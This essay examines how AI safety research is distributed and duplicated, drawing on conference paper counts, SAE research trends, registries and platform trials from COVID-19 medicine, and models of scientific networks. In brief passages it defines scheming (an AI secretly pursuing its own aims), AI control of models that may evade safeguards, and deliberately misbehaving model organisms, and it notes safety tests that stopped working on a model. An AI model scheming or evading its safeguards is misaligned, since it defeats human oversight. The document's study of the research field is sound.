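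The evidence for Hendrycks's claim about influence is weaker than the evidence about results. The claim is consistent with the enthusiasm for SAEs that followed Anthropic's announcements. But DeepMind had cut back its SAE work a month before Amodei's essay appeared, so developers did not all favour the same research direction. The counts of conference papers do not show which topics Open Philanthropy's money supported. Universities also had their own reasons to join in. Two academics quoted in Transformer listed students who needed advisers, funders who needed someone to give money to, and free pizza. Hendrycks is also not neutral, because he helped develop the rival approach that the article recommends.

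Defenders of company influence can point to Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Anthropic discovered that its own safety tests had stopped working. Outsiders could hardly have known this at the time. Academic methods sometimes have no effect on company practice because their designers did not know the practical constraints. *15 levers to influence frontier AI companies* says that outsiders who collaborate with a company learn from the inside where they can help, and that the company is more likely to use their results. It also warns that they may have to choose between speaking honestly and staying on good terms with the company, and that the company may use their work to look safer than it is.

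Both sides can be right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each of 100 outside teams has a 40 percent chance of picking an important problem, and a developer's advice is right 70 percent of the time.

| What the teams do | Useful projects if the advice is right | Useful projects if it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose for themselves | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| All follow the advice | 100 | 0 | 70 |
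| 80 follow, 20 choose for themselves | 88 | 8 | 64 |

Following the advice nearly doubles the average, but it leaves a 30 percent chance that nobody works on anything useful. Keeping 20 teams independent removes that risk and lowers the average by six projects. The table makes the first two strategies look better than they are, one by ignoring crowding on the recommended problem and the other by assuming that teams choosing for themselves have nothing else to learn from the developer.

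Developers' advice may also be less reliable on some subjects than on others. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a funder's appeal to donors, argues that companies favour research suited to their strengths, such as supervising large existing models, and may play down risks to protect their products. It suggests that outsiders are freer to disagree. The funder benefits if donors accept this argument, but the argument is consistent with the absence of the two approaches from the company papers. Outsiders can reasonably trust a developer more about a fault in its own model than about whether it is acting responsibly.

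### A small and fast-moving community

Following a developer's lead would matter less if many separate groups checked its judgement. Transformer argues that AI safety has too few such groups. The field's training programmes depend on a small circle of donors. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has alone given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Transformer warns that research in such a community can gather around a few ideas and that people can mistake agreement for evidence.

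According to one paper on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, a small, overlapping set of people wrote most of the studies claiming to find this behaviour. The paper compares them to researchers who, 50 years ago, read too much into the signs that apes made. It does not deny that scheming is a serious risk, but argues that people who already expect to find it need stricter tests.

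Insularity also has benefits. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently recruited a team, says it is far easier to take on someone familiar than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. People who trust one another can spread a negative result as quickly as a popular idea, as they did when DeepMind published its doubts about SAEs. Insularity is riskier when everyone relies on the same few experiments.

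### Drifting towards easier problems

Researchers could also converge without any company's influence, as John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2024. His *The Field of AI Alignment* compares most of the field to the drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there.

Wentworth's main mechanism is selection. One researcher, Alice, spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another subject. Another, Bob, spends the same months on an easier problem and gets results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Anyone can see his results, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work will prevent a disaster. When this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth adds that newcomers often flinch from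 the hardest part of a problem and then find reasons why a simpler version will do.

In Wentworth's account, companies are a special case of this selection. An executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will prefer a safety adviser whose theory permits it, and that theory becomes the company's official view. But the same selection would happen without the executive. Wentworth blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, arguing that they attract people without enough technical background to make progress on the hard problems, and proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a mostly separate community.

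Critics replied that easy work can lead to hard results. Many language researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching, and few people noticed some of the papers that later proved most important. Others said that Wentworth gave up too soon on the problems in the example, since no one has proved that they cannot be solved. Several doubted that physicists would do better, because theorists who cannot test their ideas may go wrong for years without finding out. The claim about flinching is hard to test, because Wentworth expects researchers who flinch to have a justification ready and does not try to answer each one.

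Wentworth assumes, without trying to prove it, that most of the field is looking in the wrong place. In the discussion afterwards, Wentworth partly exempted interpretability, saying that most of the work was poor but the pressures on it were not too bad, and that it might plausibly solve the central problems given about ten times as long. The essay therefore explains why people avoid the hardest theoretical questions better than it explains why they chose SAEs.

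Company influence and researchers' preference for easy problems can work together, because a developer that releases a free tool makes its topic easier to study. Two events in December 2025 allow a rough test of which matters more. DeepMind's announcement discouraged work that merely improved SAEs, and three weeks later Gemma Scope 2 made SAEs easier to study. SAE research should then have declined if outsiders mainly followed the company's opinions, but held up if they mainly followed convenience. The review of SAE studies by Lamsiyah and colleagues includes more from roughly the first ten months of 2026 than from all of 2025, which fits convenience better. However, the review did not count every study, publication dates lag behind the work, and DeepMind still recommended SAEs for discovering unexpected concepts.

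## Counting AI safety papers: how concentrated and how repetitive is the work?

If AI safety researchers are drifting towards the same few topics, their publications should show it. A 2026 dataset, the source of the earlier figures on company and funder links, allows a first check. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and by NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025.

A DeepSeek language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, or general capabilities. AI safety here means work on misalignment and on the risks of the most capable models. The model then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

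| Conference year | Papers on safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold. The conferences grew too, so safety's share of accepted papers rose by less, about 25-fold.

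Because safety papers are rare, even a small error rate could distort these counts. If the model had wrongly labeled 1 percent of the other papers as safety papers, about 535 of the 2,328 it counted would be mistakes. In 2019 it gave that label to 9 of 2,701 papers, so its error rate that year was below 1 percent. Recent papers may be harder to sort, since many more of them are about language models.

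### The concentration index

The concentration index is the sum of the squares of each topic's share of papers. It would be 1 if every paper were on the same topic, and 0.059 (1 ÷ 17) if the papers were split evenly among all 17 topics.

| Topic | Papers | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 0.0796 |
| Alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended) | 457 | 19.6% | 0.0385 |
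| Adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 | 12.8% | 0.0164 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12.3% | 0.0151 |
| Safeguards (filters and monitors around a model in use) | 199 | 8.5% | 0.0073 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check) | 164 | 7.0% | 0.0050 |
| Eleven smaller topics, squared separately | 267 | 11.5% | 0.0020 |
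| Total | 2,328 | 100% | 0.164 |

The concentration index is 0.164. Dividing 1 by that gives 6.1, so the papers are as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over about six topics. Interpretability alone accounts for almost half of the index.

The eleven smaller topics are dangerous-capability evaluations (55 papers), monitoring (53), multi-agent safety (45), scheming and deception (34), agent foundations (27), policy and governance (26), control (9), strategy and forecasting (8), model organisms (5), biorisk (3) and AI welfare (2). Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of idealised goal-directed systems. Control means getting useful work out of an AI that may be trying to evade its safeguards. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them.

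The effective number of topics depends heavily on how the same papers are grouped. Merging red-teaming and adversarial robustness, which are closely related, would reduce it from 6.1 to 5.1. Splitting interpretability into two equal halves would raise it to 8.1.

### Did growth narrow the field?

Those totals combine all eight years, so they cannot show a trend. The best evidence on the trend is from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found 2,182 safety papers and sorted them into 19 topics. The concentration index across those topics is 0.204, the same as if the papers were split evenly among about 4.9 topics. Across the study's seven broader groups, the index is 0.242, equivalent to an even split among about 4.1 groups.

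Between 2020 and 2025, the group that includes interpretability fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers to 32.5 percent, and agent foundations fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent. Over the same period, the combined share of three groups that mostly cover attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18 percent to 60 percent.

These figures leave out some groups' shares, but they are enough to show that the index was between 0.36 and 0.38 in 2020 and between 0.23 and 0.32 in 2025. By this measure, the field broadened as it grew, with papers spread over the equivalent of fewer than three groups in 2020 and more than three in 2025.

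The 2020 figure is uncertain because it comes from only 34 papers. In the first dataset, the largest topic that year was instead adversarial robustness, which stayed ahead until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Both studies started from 3,669 accepted papers for 2020 at the three conferences they share, so the difference probably comes mainly from definitions. Silva and Oduro put the robustness of narrow image-recognition models in a separate reliability class, but they counted interpretability as safety even when it used toy models.

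The field may also have narrowed in the kinds of systems it studies, which topic shares do not capture. Silva and Oduro link the new mix of topics to a general move towards large language models, so researchers may now be asking more varied questions about fewer kinds of systems.

### How definitions change the size of the field

Other counts use broader definitions or different sources. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of conference papers for keywords, and included work on discrimination and factual accuracy. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* searched arXiv preprints for a set of safety terms and counted each paper once.

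| Count | Source of papers | Safety papers in 2025 | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 dataset | Three machine learning conferences | 744 | 6.1% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten machine learning, language and ethics conferences | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading machine learning and language conferences | over 2,000 | about 12% |
| *A Genealogy of AI Safety* | arXiv | 3,813 | – |

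The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses an even broader definition. In its *How we define AI safety*, the term covers research on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal side effects in real-world use, which includes large bodies of work on fairness and on data poisoning (tampering with training data). ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, whereas the 2026 dataset has 114 from 2019 to 2022. Much of the gap comes from ETO covering a wider range of publications, and some comes from its broader definition.

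The effect of definitions is clearest where two studies classified the same papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) labelled as safety 1,882 papers that Silva and Oduro also examined. Silva and Oduro classified only 27 percent of them as safety, with 31 percent under reliability, 32 percent under general machine learning and 10 percent under ethics.

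### The shallow review

The annual Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety sorts the field by research agenda, a looser unit than a topic. Papers belong to the same agenda if they share methods, aims or a circle of collaborators. According to its *Methodology*, the 2025 edition kept 700 to 800 of about 3,300 links collected from arXiv, online forums, newsletters and Twitter. The review is called shallow because its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry.

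The review lists 772 outputs under 74 agendas, counting an output once for each agenda it appears under. The concentration index is 0.024, which is what an even split among about 42 agendas would give, compared with six topics in the conference dataset.

Most of that difference comes from how finely each list divides the work. The review splits interpretability into 14 agendas, including sparse coding, lie detectors and the study of how models change during training. Together, those 14 account for 202 of the 772 outputs, or 26 percent, close to interpretability's 28 percent of conference papers.

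The review is a poor guide to trends because its compilers redefine the agendas they use to group papers every year. They also tried having AI group the papers automatically, but were not happy with the results. The number of links rose from about 300 in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, but the compilers say they looked harder, and they estimate that the field grows by only about 20 percent a year.

### Topics that look empty

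The two lists differ most on small topics. Control has 9 conference papers in eight years, but the review lists 22 outputs on it from one year. Much of the work on control appears in preprints, company reports and forum posts, so the conference figures alone make it look as if hardly anybody works on the topic. Safeguards show the opposite pattern, with 199 conference papers but only 6 outputs in the review.

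Silva and Oduro describe research on catastrophic risks as almost absent from the conferences. They found 28 papers across four topics (control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biorisk), or 1.3 percent of safety papers. The 2026 dataset has 101 papers on the same topics, or 4.3 percent, which is still a small share but three times as large. Silva and Oduro excluded workshops and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where some evaluation papers probably appear.

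A topic can seem to have few papers because earlier work used a different name for it. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found hardly any preprints on agent foundations before 2024, and explains that the name is newer than the research. Lists also leave out some topics. AI welfare has two conference papers, and the shallow review deliberately excludes AI rights and policy.

The evidence for some gaps is more convincing. Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for work on how relying on AI affects people's minds, including deskilling (losing an ability by handing the task to a machine) and addiction. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found 10 on cognitive and mental health and none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, but it would have to miss a great many to change this result. The gap is limited to AI conferences, since Chalkidis and Søgaard cite studies of these harms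 from elsewhere. None of the 17 topics in the 2026 dataset is about deskilling, so its topic counts could not have revealed the gap.

Silva and Oduro were mainly interested in race. Of their 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none mentions Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because their definitions put most work on social bias in the ethics class. They therefore also checked all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class, and found that only 3 describe racial harm in safety terms. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5 percent of all the papers in the study.

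### Why concentration is not redundancy

A field can be concentrated without being repetitive. If 100 papers all study interpretability but each answers a different question, the concentration index is 1 and none of the work is redundant. If 100 papers are instead spread evenly over ten topics, and each topic consists of five pairs, with both papers in a pair reporting the same result, the index is only 0.1, but half of the papers may be duplicated work.

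To measure redundancy, one has to compare papers with each other. There are at least four ways to do this.

| Method | What it would find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the text of papers | Similar ideas in similar words | The same idea in another community's vocabulary |
| Look for papers that make the same claim within weeks of each other | Teams that worked in parallel | Repeats years later, and teams that gave up when scooped |
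| Look for similar papers that do not cite each other | Authors who probably missed earlier work | Needless repeats that do cite the original |
| Have experts read a sample | Whether a repeat added evidence | Uncommon kinds of repeat, unless the sample is large |

The first three can also count replication as duplicated work. For example, the two founding papers on sparse autoencoders could look like duplicates, though each supplied evidence that the other lacked. Two papers with nearly identical abstracts may also reach opposite conclusions.

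Nobody appears to have used any of these methods to estimate how much AI safety research is redundant, but a few studies come close. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 AI safety papers with those of 1,770 AI ethics papers. They converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the average similarity between the two groups for each year. The groups have become more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to the typical ethics paper. According to the study, AI writing tools may explain some of the recent rise by making everyone's prose more similar.

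An average of this kind reveals very little about duplicates. If each group had 500 papers in a year, there would be 250,000 pairs. Fifty pairs of near-identical papers would make up 0.02 percent of them and leave the average almost unchanged. Finding duplicates would require examining the most similar pairs individually.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that when two communities ignore each other, one can rediscover the other's ideas without citing them. AI safety and AI ethics seem separate enough for this to happen. Among 6,442 safety and ethics papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5 percent of papers supplied more than 85 percent of the connections between the two. They studied co-authorship because they considered citations a noisier signal, but people who never write together may still read each other's work.

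A much larger comparison would now be fairly easy. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers with AI-written summaries. Its creator started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude pick out those that were clearly about safety. The creator has the impression that most of the papers are not substantive and that many exist to build academic careers. That is one newcomer's opinion, and a paper can be unimportant without repeating earlier work. A reader suggested grouping the papers by the similarity of their text, which would be a good first step towards finding duplicated work. The database would still miss most forum posts, because it relies on citations between papers.

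The nearest example of a hand-checked sample is a pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). Navaie read ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from zero to 28 percent. New papers can also fail this test simply because replications come later, as Nanda's did for Anthropic's first paper on sparse autoencoders. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the field's main problem is too much checking.

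A better study could pick 100 of the 2,328 papers at random, use a program to find the ten most similar earlier papers for each, and have experts judge whether the newer paper adds anything to them. That makes 1,000 comparisons, or about 250 hours of work at 15 minutes each. Comparing the 100 papers only with each other would miss most duplicates, since the chance that a given paper's duplicate is also in the sample is only about 4 percent. If the experts judged 10 of the 100 papers redundant, the true share would probably lie between 6 and 17 percent. It could be higher if the program missed older work that used different vocabulary.

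People should also check the programs' output. A researcher whose work appeared in the 2025 shallow review pointed out that three of the listed titles matched no real paper, although the links were correct. A false title could make two different papers look like duplicates, or hide a real duplicate.

### How large a share is too large?

The right share of papers for each topic depends on how valuable the topics are and how quickly their returns diminish, so there is no fixed percentage above which a topic is crowded.

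Suppose 100 researchers divide themselves between topics A and B. Each topic's output is its value times n^λ, where n is the number of researchers working on it and λ is the exponent from the research production function. The division is best when one more researcher would add as much to A as to B.

| Value of A compared with B | Best share for A if λ is 0.2 | Best share for A if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
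| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Three times as high | 80% | 90% |

If A is three times as valuable and λ is 0.5, A is not crowded even with 85 percent of the researchers, but if the topics are equally valuable, it is crowded at 55 percent. To call interpretability crowded at 28 percent of papers, one would have to say what share it ought to have. That requires a judgement about how much it could reduce the risks from AI, which paper counts don't measure.

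Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Sparse Coding* estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers worked on sparse coding in 2025, and lists 44 outputs. For safeguards, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates more than 100 people and lists 6 outputs. Sparse coding therefore had at least seven times as many listed outputs per person. Its researchers were not necessarily more productive, since people who build safeguards inside companies may have little reason to publish, or may not be allowed to.

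Publications have also grown faster than headcount. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety grew from the equivalent of about 300 full-time staff in 2022 to 600 in 2025. Over the same period, safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. The headcount covers known safety organisations, so it probably misses many of the academics who wrote those papers.

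Ranking the topics by funding gives yet another order. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traced about $1 million in individual grants to interpretability and about $97 million to evaluations, while the conference dataset has 657 papers on interpretability and 55 on dangerous-capability evaluations. Neither set of figures shows which topic gets more effort. Companies pay for much of the interpretability work without awarding grants, and most of the evaluation money is funding for new government institutes, which also do other work.

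A better way to detect crowding is to estimate what the next project would add. Smith and colleagues' test of sparse autoencoders came close to this, because the poor result gave them a reason to move people to other work, which a count of that year's papers on the technique would not have done.

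## Registries, shared platforms and split portfolios: attempts to reduce duplicated work

To avoid repeating a project, researchers first have to know that someone else is doing it. In medicine they can often look this up, because many researchers have to publicly register a study before they start.

### Registries of planned work

A registry is a public database in which researchers describe a study before carrying it out. The Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of medical research ethics, calls on researchers to register every study on people before the first participant joins (*Where to prospectively register a systematic review*). American and European law also requires registration for some trials. None of these rules covers systematic reviews, which gather and assess earlier studies.

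Trial registries did not prevent the rush into hydroxychloroquine. *Open science saves lives* reports that 218 registered trials of the drug were under way or finished by 26 April 2020. Fincham and colleagues examined 357 registered trials of hydroxychloroquine, steroids and vitamin D for COVID-19. The registries listed 159 as ongoing, but many of those entries had not been updated in over a year. Only 57 percent of the 357 trials listed an email address, which made it harder for teams to collaborate.

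New results may have led researchers to stop trials that registration had not prevented. They withdrew, suspended or terminated 36 percent of the hydroxychloroquine trials, compared with 21 percent of the steroid trials and 9 percent of the vitamin D trials. Their reasons included evidence that the drug did not work, but they also included trouble finding patients.

PROSPERO, a register of systematic reviews run from the University of York, opened in 2011. *The nuts and bolts of PROSPERO* lists reducing unplanned duplication among the register's purposes. During the pandemic, PROSPERO staff published COVID-19 registrations within a day on weekdays and added a one-click search by topic. Beresford, Walker and Stewart (2022), in *Extent and nature of duplication in PROSPERO using COVID-19-related registrations*, checked 1,054 of these registrations and found that 138 (13 percent) were made when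 a similar one was already public. Among reviews of treatments, the share was 20 percent, and 14 of those repeats were on hydroxychloroquine.

Most of the 41 authors who answered a survey had known about the earlier reviews. Only eight said they had searched the register and found nothing similar, and some of those had typed little more than "COVID-19". When Beresford and colleagues repeated the more specific searches, they found the earlier review every time. The other authors mostly said that their question or planned analysis was different, that the earlier review was poor, or that new studies had appeared. These can be good reasons to repeat a review, but only four of the 138 public records gave a reason. In 24 cases, somebody had already registered a "living" review of the same question, which its authors would keep updating.

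The study does not show whether PROSPERO reduced duplication. It has no record of researchers who saw a similar review and chose another question, and no comparison with a period without the register. It also could not include unregistered reviews. *Duplication and nonregistration of COVID‐19 systematic reviews* found that only 4 of 31 early reviews mentioned a publicly registered protocol.

Structural genomics groups had a similar register, a public database called TargetDB. It showed which proteins each group had chosen and how far the work had got, so a group could avoid a protein that another had nearly finished. But these groups had much less to gain from publishing first than other crystallographers did, so even if they rarely repeated one another's work, TargetDB might not be the reason.

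### One protocol for many treatments

A platform trial goes further than a registry by putting separate teams into the same study. It tests several treatments under one protocol, usually against a shared control group, and its organisers can add or drop treatments without starting a new trial. Suppose testing each of four drugs takes 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on usual care. Four separate trials would need 12,000 patients, but a platform trial with one control group would need 7,500.

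Researchers at Oxford launched RECOVERY, a trial of this kind, in hospitals across the United Kingdom in March 2020. In early June, less than three months after the first patient joined, its organisers stopped giving patients hydroxychloroquine. Within 28 days, 27.0 percent of the 1,561 patients on the drug had died, compared with 25.0 percent of the 3,155 on usual care. Later that month, the organisers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the patients given the steroid, 22.9 percent died, compared with 25.7 percent of those not given it. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3 and 41.4 percent.

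With one protocol, RECOVERY's researchers had answered two questions that dozens of small trials could not have settled separately. But RECOVERY ran in Britain's national health service, and the country's chief medical officers urged hospitals to enrol patients in a few priority trials. Most trials lack such help, and small trials continued elsewhere. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* describes a "hype train" in early COVID-19 research and suggests that a lack of coordinating institutions caused it. In its sample, researchers discontinued 17.3 percent of the trials that tested an intervention.

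When drugs are tested under a shared protocol, one error can also affect all the results. If the control patients happen to be unusually healthy, every drug compared with them looks worse than it is. The World Health Organization's separate Solidarity trial therefore provided useful replication when it also found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths.

### Sharing what is expensive to make

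Researchers can also save one another work by giving away tools, such as the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in Gemma Scope. To train them, Google DeepMind used over a fifth of the computing that had trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, or about 6.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. A rented chip performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 175,000 hours to do this, at a cost of $210,000 to $350,000 if it rents for $1.20 to $2.00 an hour. Producing and storing the activations, which filled more than 20 million gigabytes, would cost extra.

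How much money the release saved depends on what other researchers would have done without it. If three groups would have trained an equivalent set, it saved them roughly $630,000 to $1 million. It would have saved nothing for a hundred students who could never have afforded the training, though it would have given them a method they could use.

A free tool can also crowd a field, because a student with three months might reasonably choose the method it supports even if another is somewhat more promising. The tool's faults also affect the work of everyone who uses it.

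Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, measured both effects of sharing by running the contest mentioned earlier, in which 733 people wrote software to analyse genetic sequences. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group couldn't see each other's solutions until the two weeks were over. The second could see and reuse every solution immediately, and half of the prize money went to people whose work the winners had used. The third switched from secrecy to sharing after a week.

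| | Secret throughout | Secret, then shared | Shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted a solution | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Solutions submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Sharing throughout produced the best solution with far less work, but fewer people took part and they tried fewer approaches. The concentration index across approaches was 0.149 with sharing, equivalent to an even split among about seven approaches, and 0.099 with secrecy, equivalent to an even split among about ten.

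Boudreau and Lakhani ran each version of their contest only once, and they warn that sharing would not always produce better solutions. The contest was unusually well suited to sharing because a computer scored each solution accurately and everyone could see which was best. Researchers working on SAEs had no such score, so they could not be sure that the most popular approach was the best.

### Credit for second place and for failure

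Journals can reduce the pressure to race by giving more credit to researchers who are scooped. PLOS Biology announced in 2018 that it would consider a scooped paper submitted within six months of the first paper. Hill and Stein interpret such grace periods as an attempt to reduce the reward for coming first, but do not test the effect of these policies.

The earlier example of two crystallography teams shows how this could work. The runner-up received half the credit for its structure, so both teams hurried and finished in six months. If the runner-up's share were 70 percent, each team would do better to take the full year, whatever the other did. A journal's promise might also help by correcting scientists' exaggerated fear of being scooped.

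Still, scoop protection does not stop two teams from solving the same structure. It makes second place more valuable, which could attract more teams into races, so the field might get both better structures and more duplicated work. Journals also control only part of the credit. In an earlier version of their study, Hill and Stein found that a well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 66 percent of the two teams' combined citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 47 percent.

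Publishing failures reduces duplication more directly. Suppose an idea is wrong but looks promising, and teams test it one after another until one publishes a negative result. If each team has a 30 percent chance of publishing, teams will run an average of 3.3 tests. At 90 percent, the average falls to 1.1.

Registered reports are meant to make the publication of null results more likely. Researchers send a journal their question and methods before they have results. If the journal accepts the study, it agrees to publish whatever they find, provided they follow the plan. Reviewers can also point out at that stage that somebody has already done the work. The drawbacks are a delay before the study can start and an extra round of reviewing, which is a serious burden in a field that already lacks reviewers.

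### Funders that split their money

A funder can spread researchers across methods even when each researcher would prefer the most popular one. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, recommend giving most of the money to the most promising theories and reserving smaller amounts for others. Long-term grants could protect laboratories working on unpopular theories, since equipment and training can make it expensive to change direction. They add that it may be fair to compensate researchers in these laboratories, who are less likely to get credit for a discovery.

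Operation Warp Speed, the American government's COVID-19 vaccine programme, split its support this way in 2020 by backing six vaccines, two for each of three technologies. Suppose each technology has a 50 percent chance of being workable, and each vaccine has a 60 percent chance of success if its technology is. Six vaccines that all use one technology would have about a 50 percent chance of producing at least one success, compared with about 80 percent for two vaccines from each of the three technologies. American regulators authorised both messenger-RNA vaccines in December 2020 but did not authorise the first of the two protein vaccines until July 2022, and nobody could have been sure of that order in advance.

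Dividing money among theories is harder when experts disagree about which ones are promising. Wu and O'Connor suggest a lottery for such cases. Reviewers would reject the clearly weak proposals, perhaps accept the few best, and choose among the rest at random, possibly giving better odds to the ones they prefer. Some unusual projects would then get funded without anyone having to identify the right ones. A lottery would have less effect where public funders supply little of the money. American businesses, which choose projects for their own reasons, fund 72 percent of the country's research and development.

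### Lists and maps in AI safety

AI safety has less formal versions of these tools. The SPAR fellowship lists its projects before they begin, so other researchers can see some upcoming work. The annual shallow review mostly lists finished work, along with criticisms of each research agenda and the names of people to contact. Because it also covers only public information, two teams that started the same project last month could not learn of the overlap from it. Its compilers are considering updating it continuously.

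Funding calls that name their topics, as OpenAI's did in 2023, can work in either direction. They spread people out if the funder has picked neglected topics, and concentrate them if it has picked popular ones. (arXiv's limit on submissions does neither, since it restricts papers and not projects.)

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these lists or calls changed what people worked on. A fellowship could easily test this by asking applicants for their preferred topic, showing a random half of them a map of current work, and then asking everyone again.

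### Zollman's objection

All of these tools except secrecy and split funding help researchers learn more about one another's work. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) used a model to argue that this can make a community less reliable.

1. Doctors choose between two treatments. They know that A works 50 percent of the time. B actually works 50.1 percent of the time, but for all they know it could be 49.9 percent.
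2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better.
3. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment seems better. Only the doctors who choose B learn anything new, because everybody already knows how well A works.
4. Each doctor updates that confidence by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
5. The process ends when everyone is almost certain that B is better, or when everyone has chosen A. In the second case nobody will ever test B again.

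Misleading results are common in this model. B should succeed about 501 times in a batch of 1,000, but about one batch in ten has 480 successes or fewer. A batch with exactly 480 lowers the odds that B is better by about 15 percent, so any doctor who was less than 54 percent confident in B gives it up. If everyone is connected, everyone sees that batch, and the whole community may abandon B. If the doctors form a ring in which each hears from only two neighbours, only three doctors see it. The others keep testing B, and their results can later correct the mistake.

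Zollman found that highly connected communities agreed sooner, but sparsely connected ones were more likely to agree on the better treatment. Doctors in the highly connected communities see all the evidence, unlike people in an information cascade. They settle on the worse treatment when they stop using the better one and so stop producing evidence about it.

Wu and O'Connor repeat Zollman's example of stomach ulcers. An influential study in 1954 convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they concentrated on acid as the cause of ulcers. The study was flawed, but nobody overturned its conclusion until Warren and Marshall did in 1983. If fewer researchers had known about the 1954 study, some might have kept looking for bacteria.

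### How far the result holds

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. They found that sparse networks help only when the problem is hard, meaning that the community is small, each batch of data is small, and the two treatments are almost equally good. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the advantage disappeared once treatment B's success rate reached 52.5 percent. At that rate, only about 5 percent of batches make the better treatment look worse, compared with 46 percent in Zollman's version.

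Isolation made larger communities much slower. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected community chose the better treatment 99.12 percent of the time and the ring did so every time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected community.

Rosenstock and colleagues suggest letting researchers keep communicating while making sure that some continue to test the less promising option. They also suggest requiring more data before a community settles a question. In a related model where people sometimes tried the option they thought worse, densely connected groups did better than sparsely connected ones. This is a good argument for split funding, which can support work on a second method without hiding any results.

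Experiments with people have produced mixed results. Wu and O'Connor describe one in which teams of six built on earlier inventions, and the fully connected teams failed to reach the most advanced ones. Another experiment found that poorly connected groups were worse at solving problems. In a study of published claims about how drugs affect genes, Wu, Li and Evans found that claims from communities centred on a few frequent collaborators were much less likely to replicate, apparently because those scientists relied on the same methods and earlier papers. This finding supports keeping methods independent more than keeping results secret.

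In other models, copying seems more dangerous than communicating. Louis and Dubova (*Nothing Deceives Like Success*, 2026) ran 2,301 simulations in which scientists collected data, built theories and copied parts of one another's. The scientists could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data they had, while Louis and Dubova could also check it against the truth. Communities that preferred to copy apparently successful theories discarded bad ones efficiently, but explored less and missed better ones. They also overestimated their theories more, because a theory can fit the available data well and fail elsewhere. In simulations by the philosopher Jingyi Wu (*Better than best*, 2024), groups whose members followed a random solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always followed the best one.

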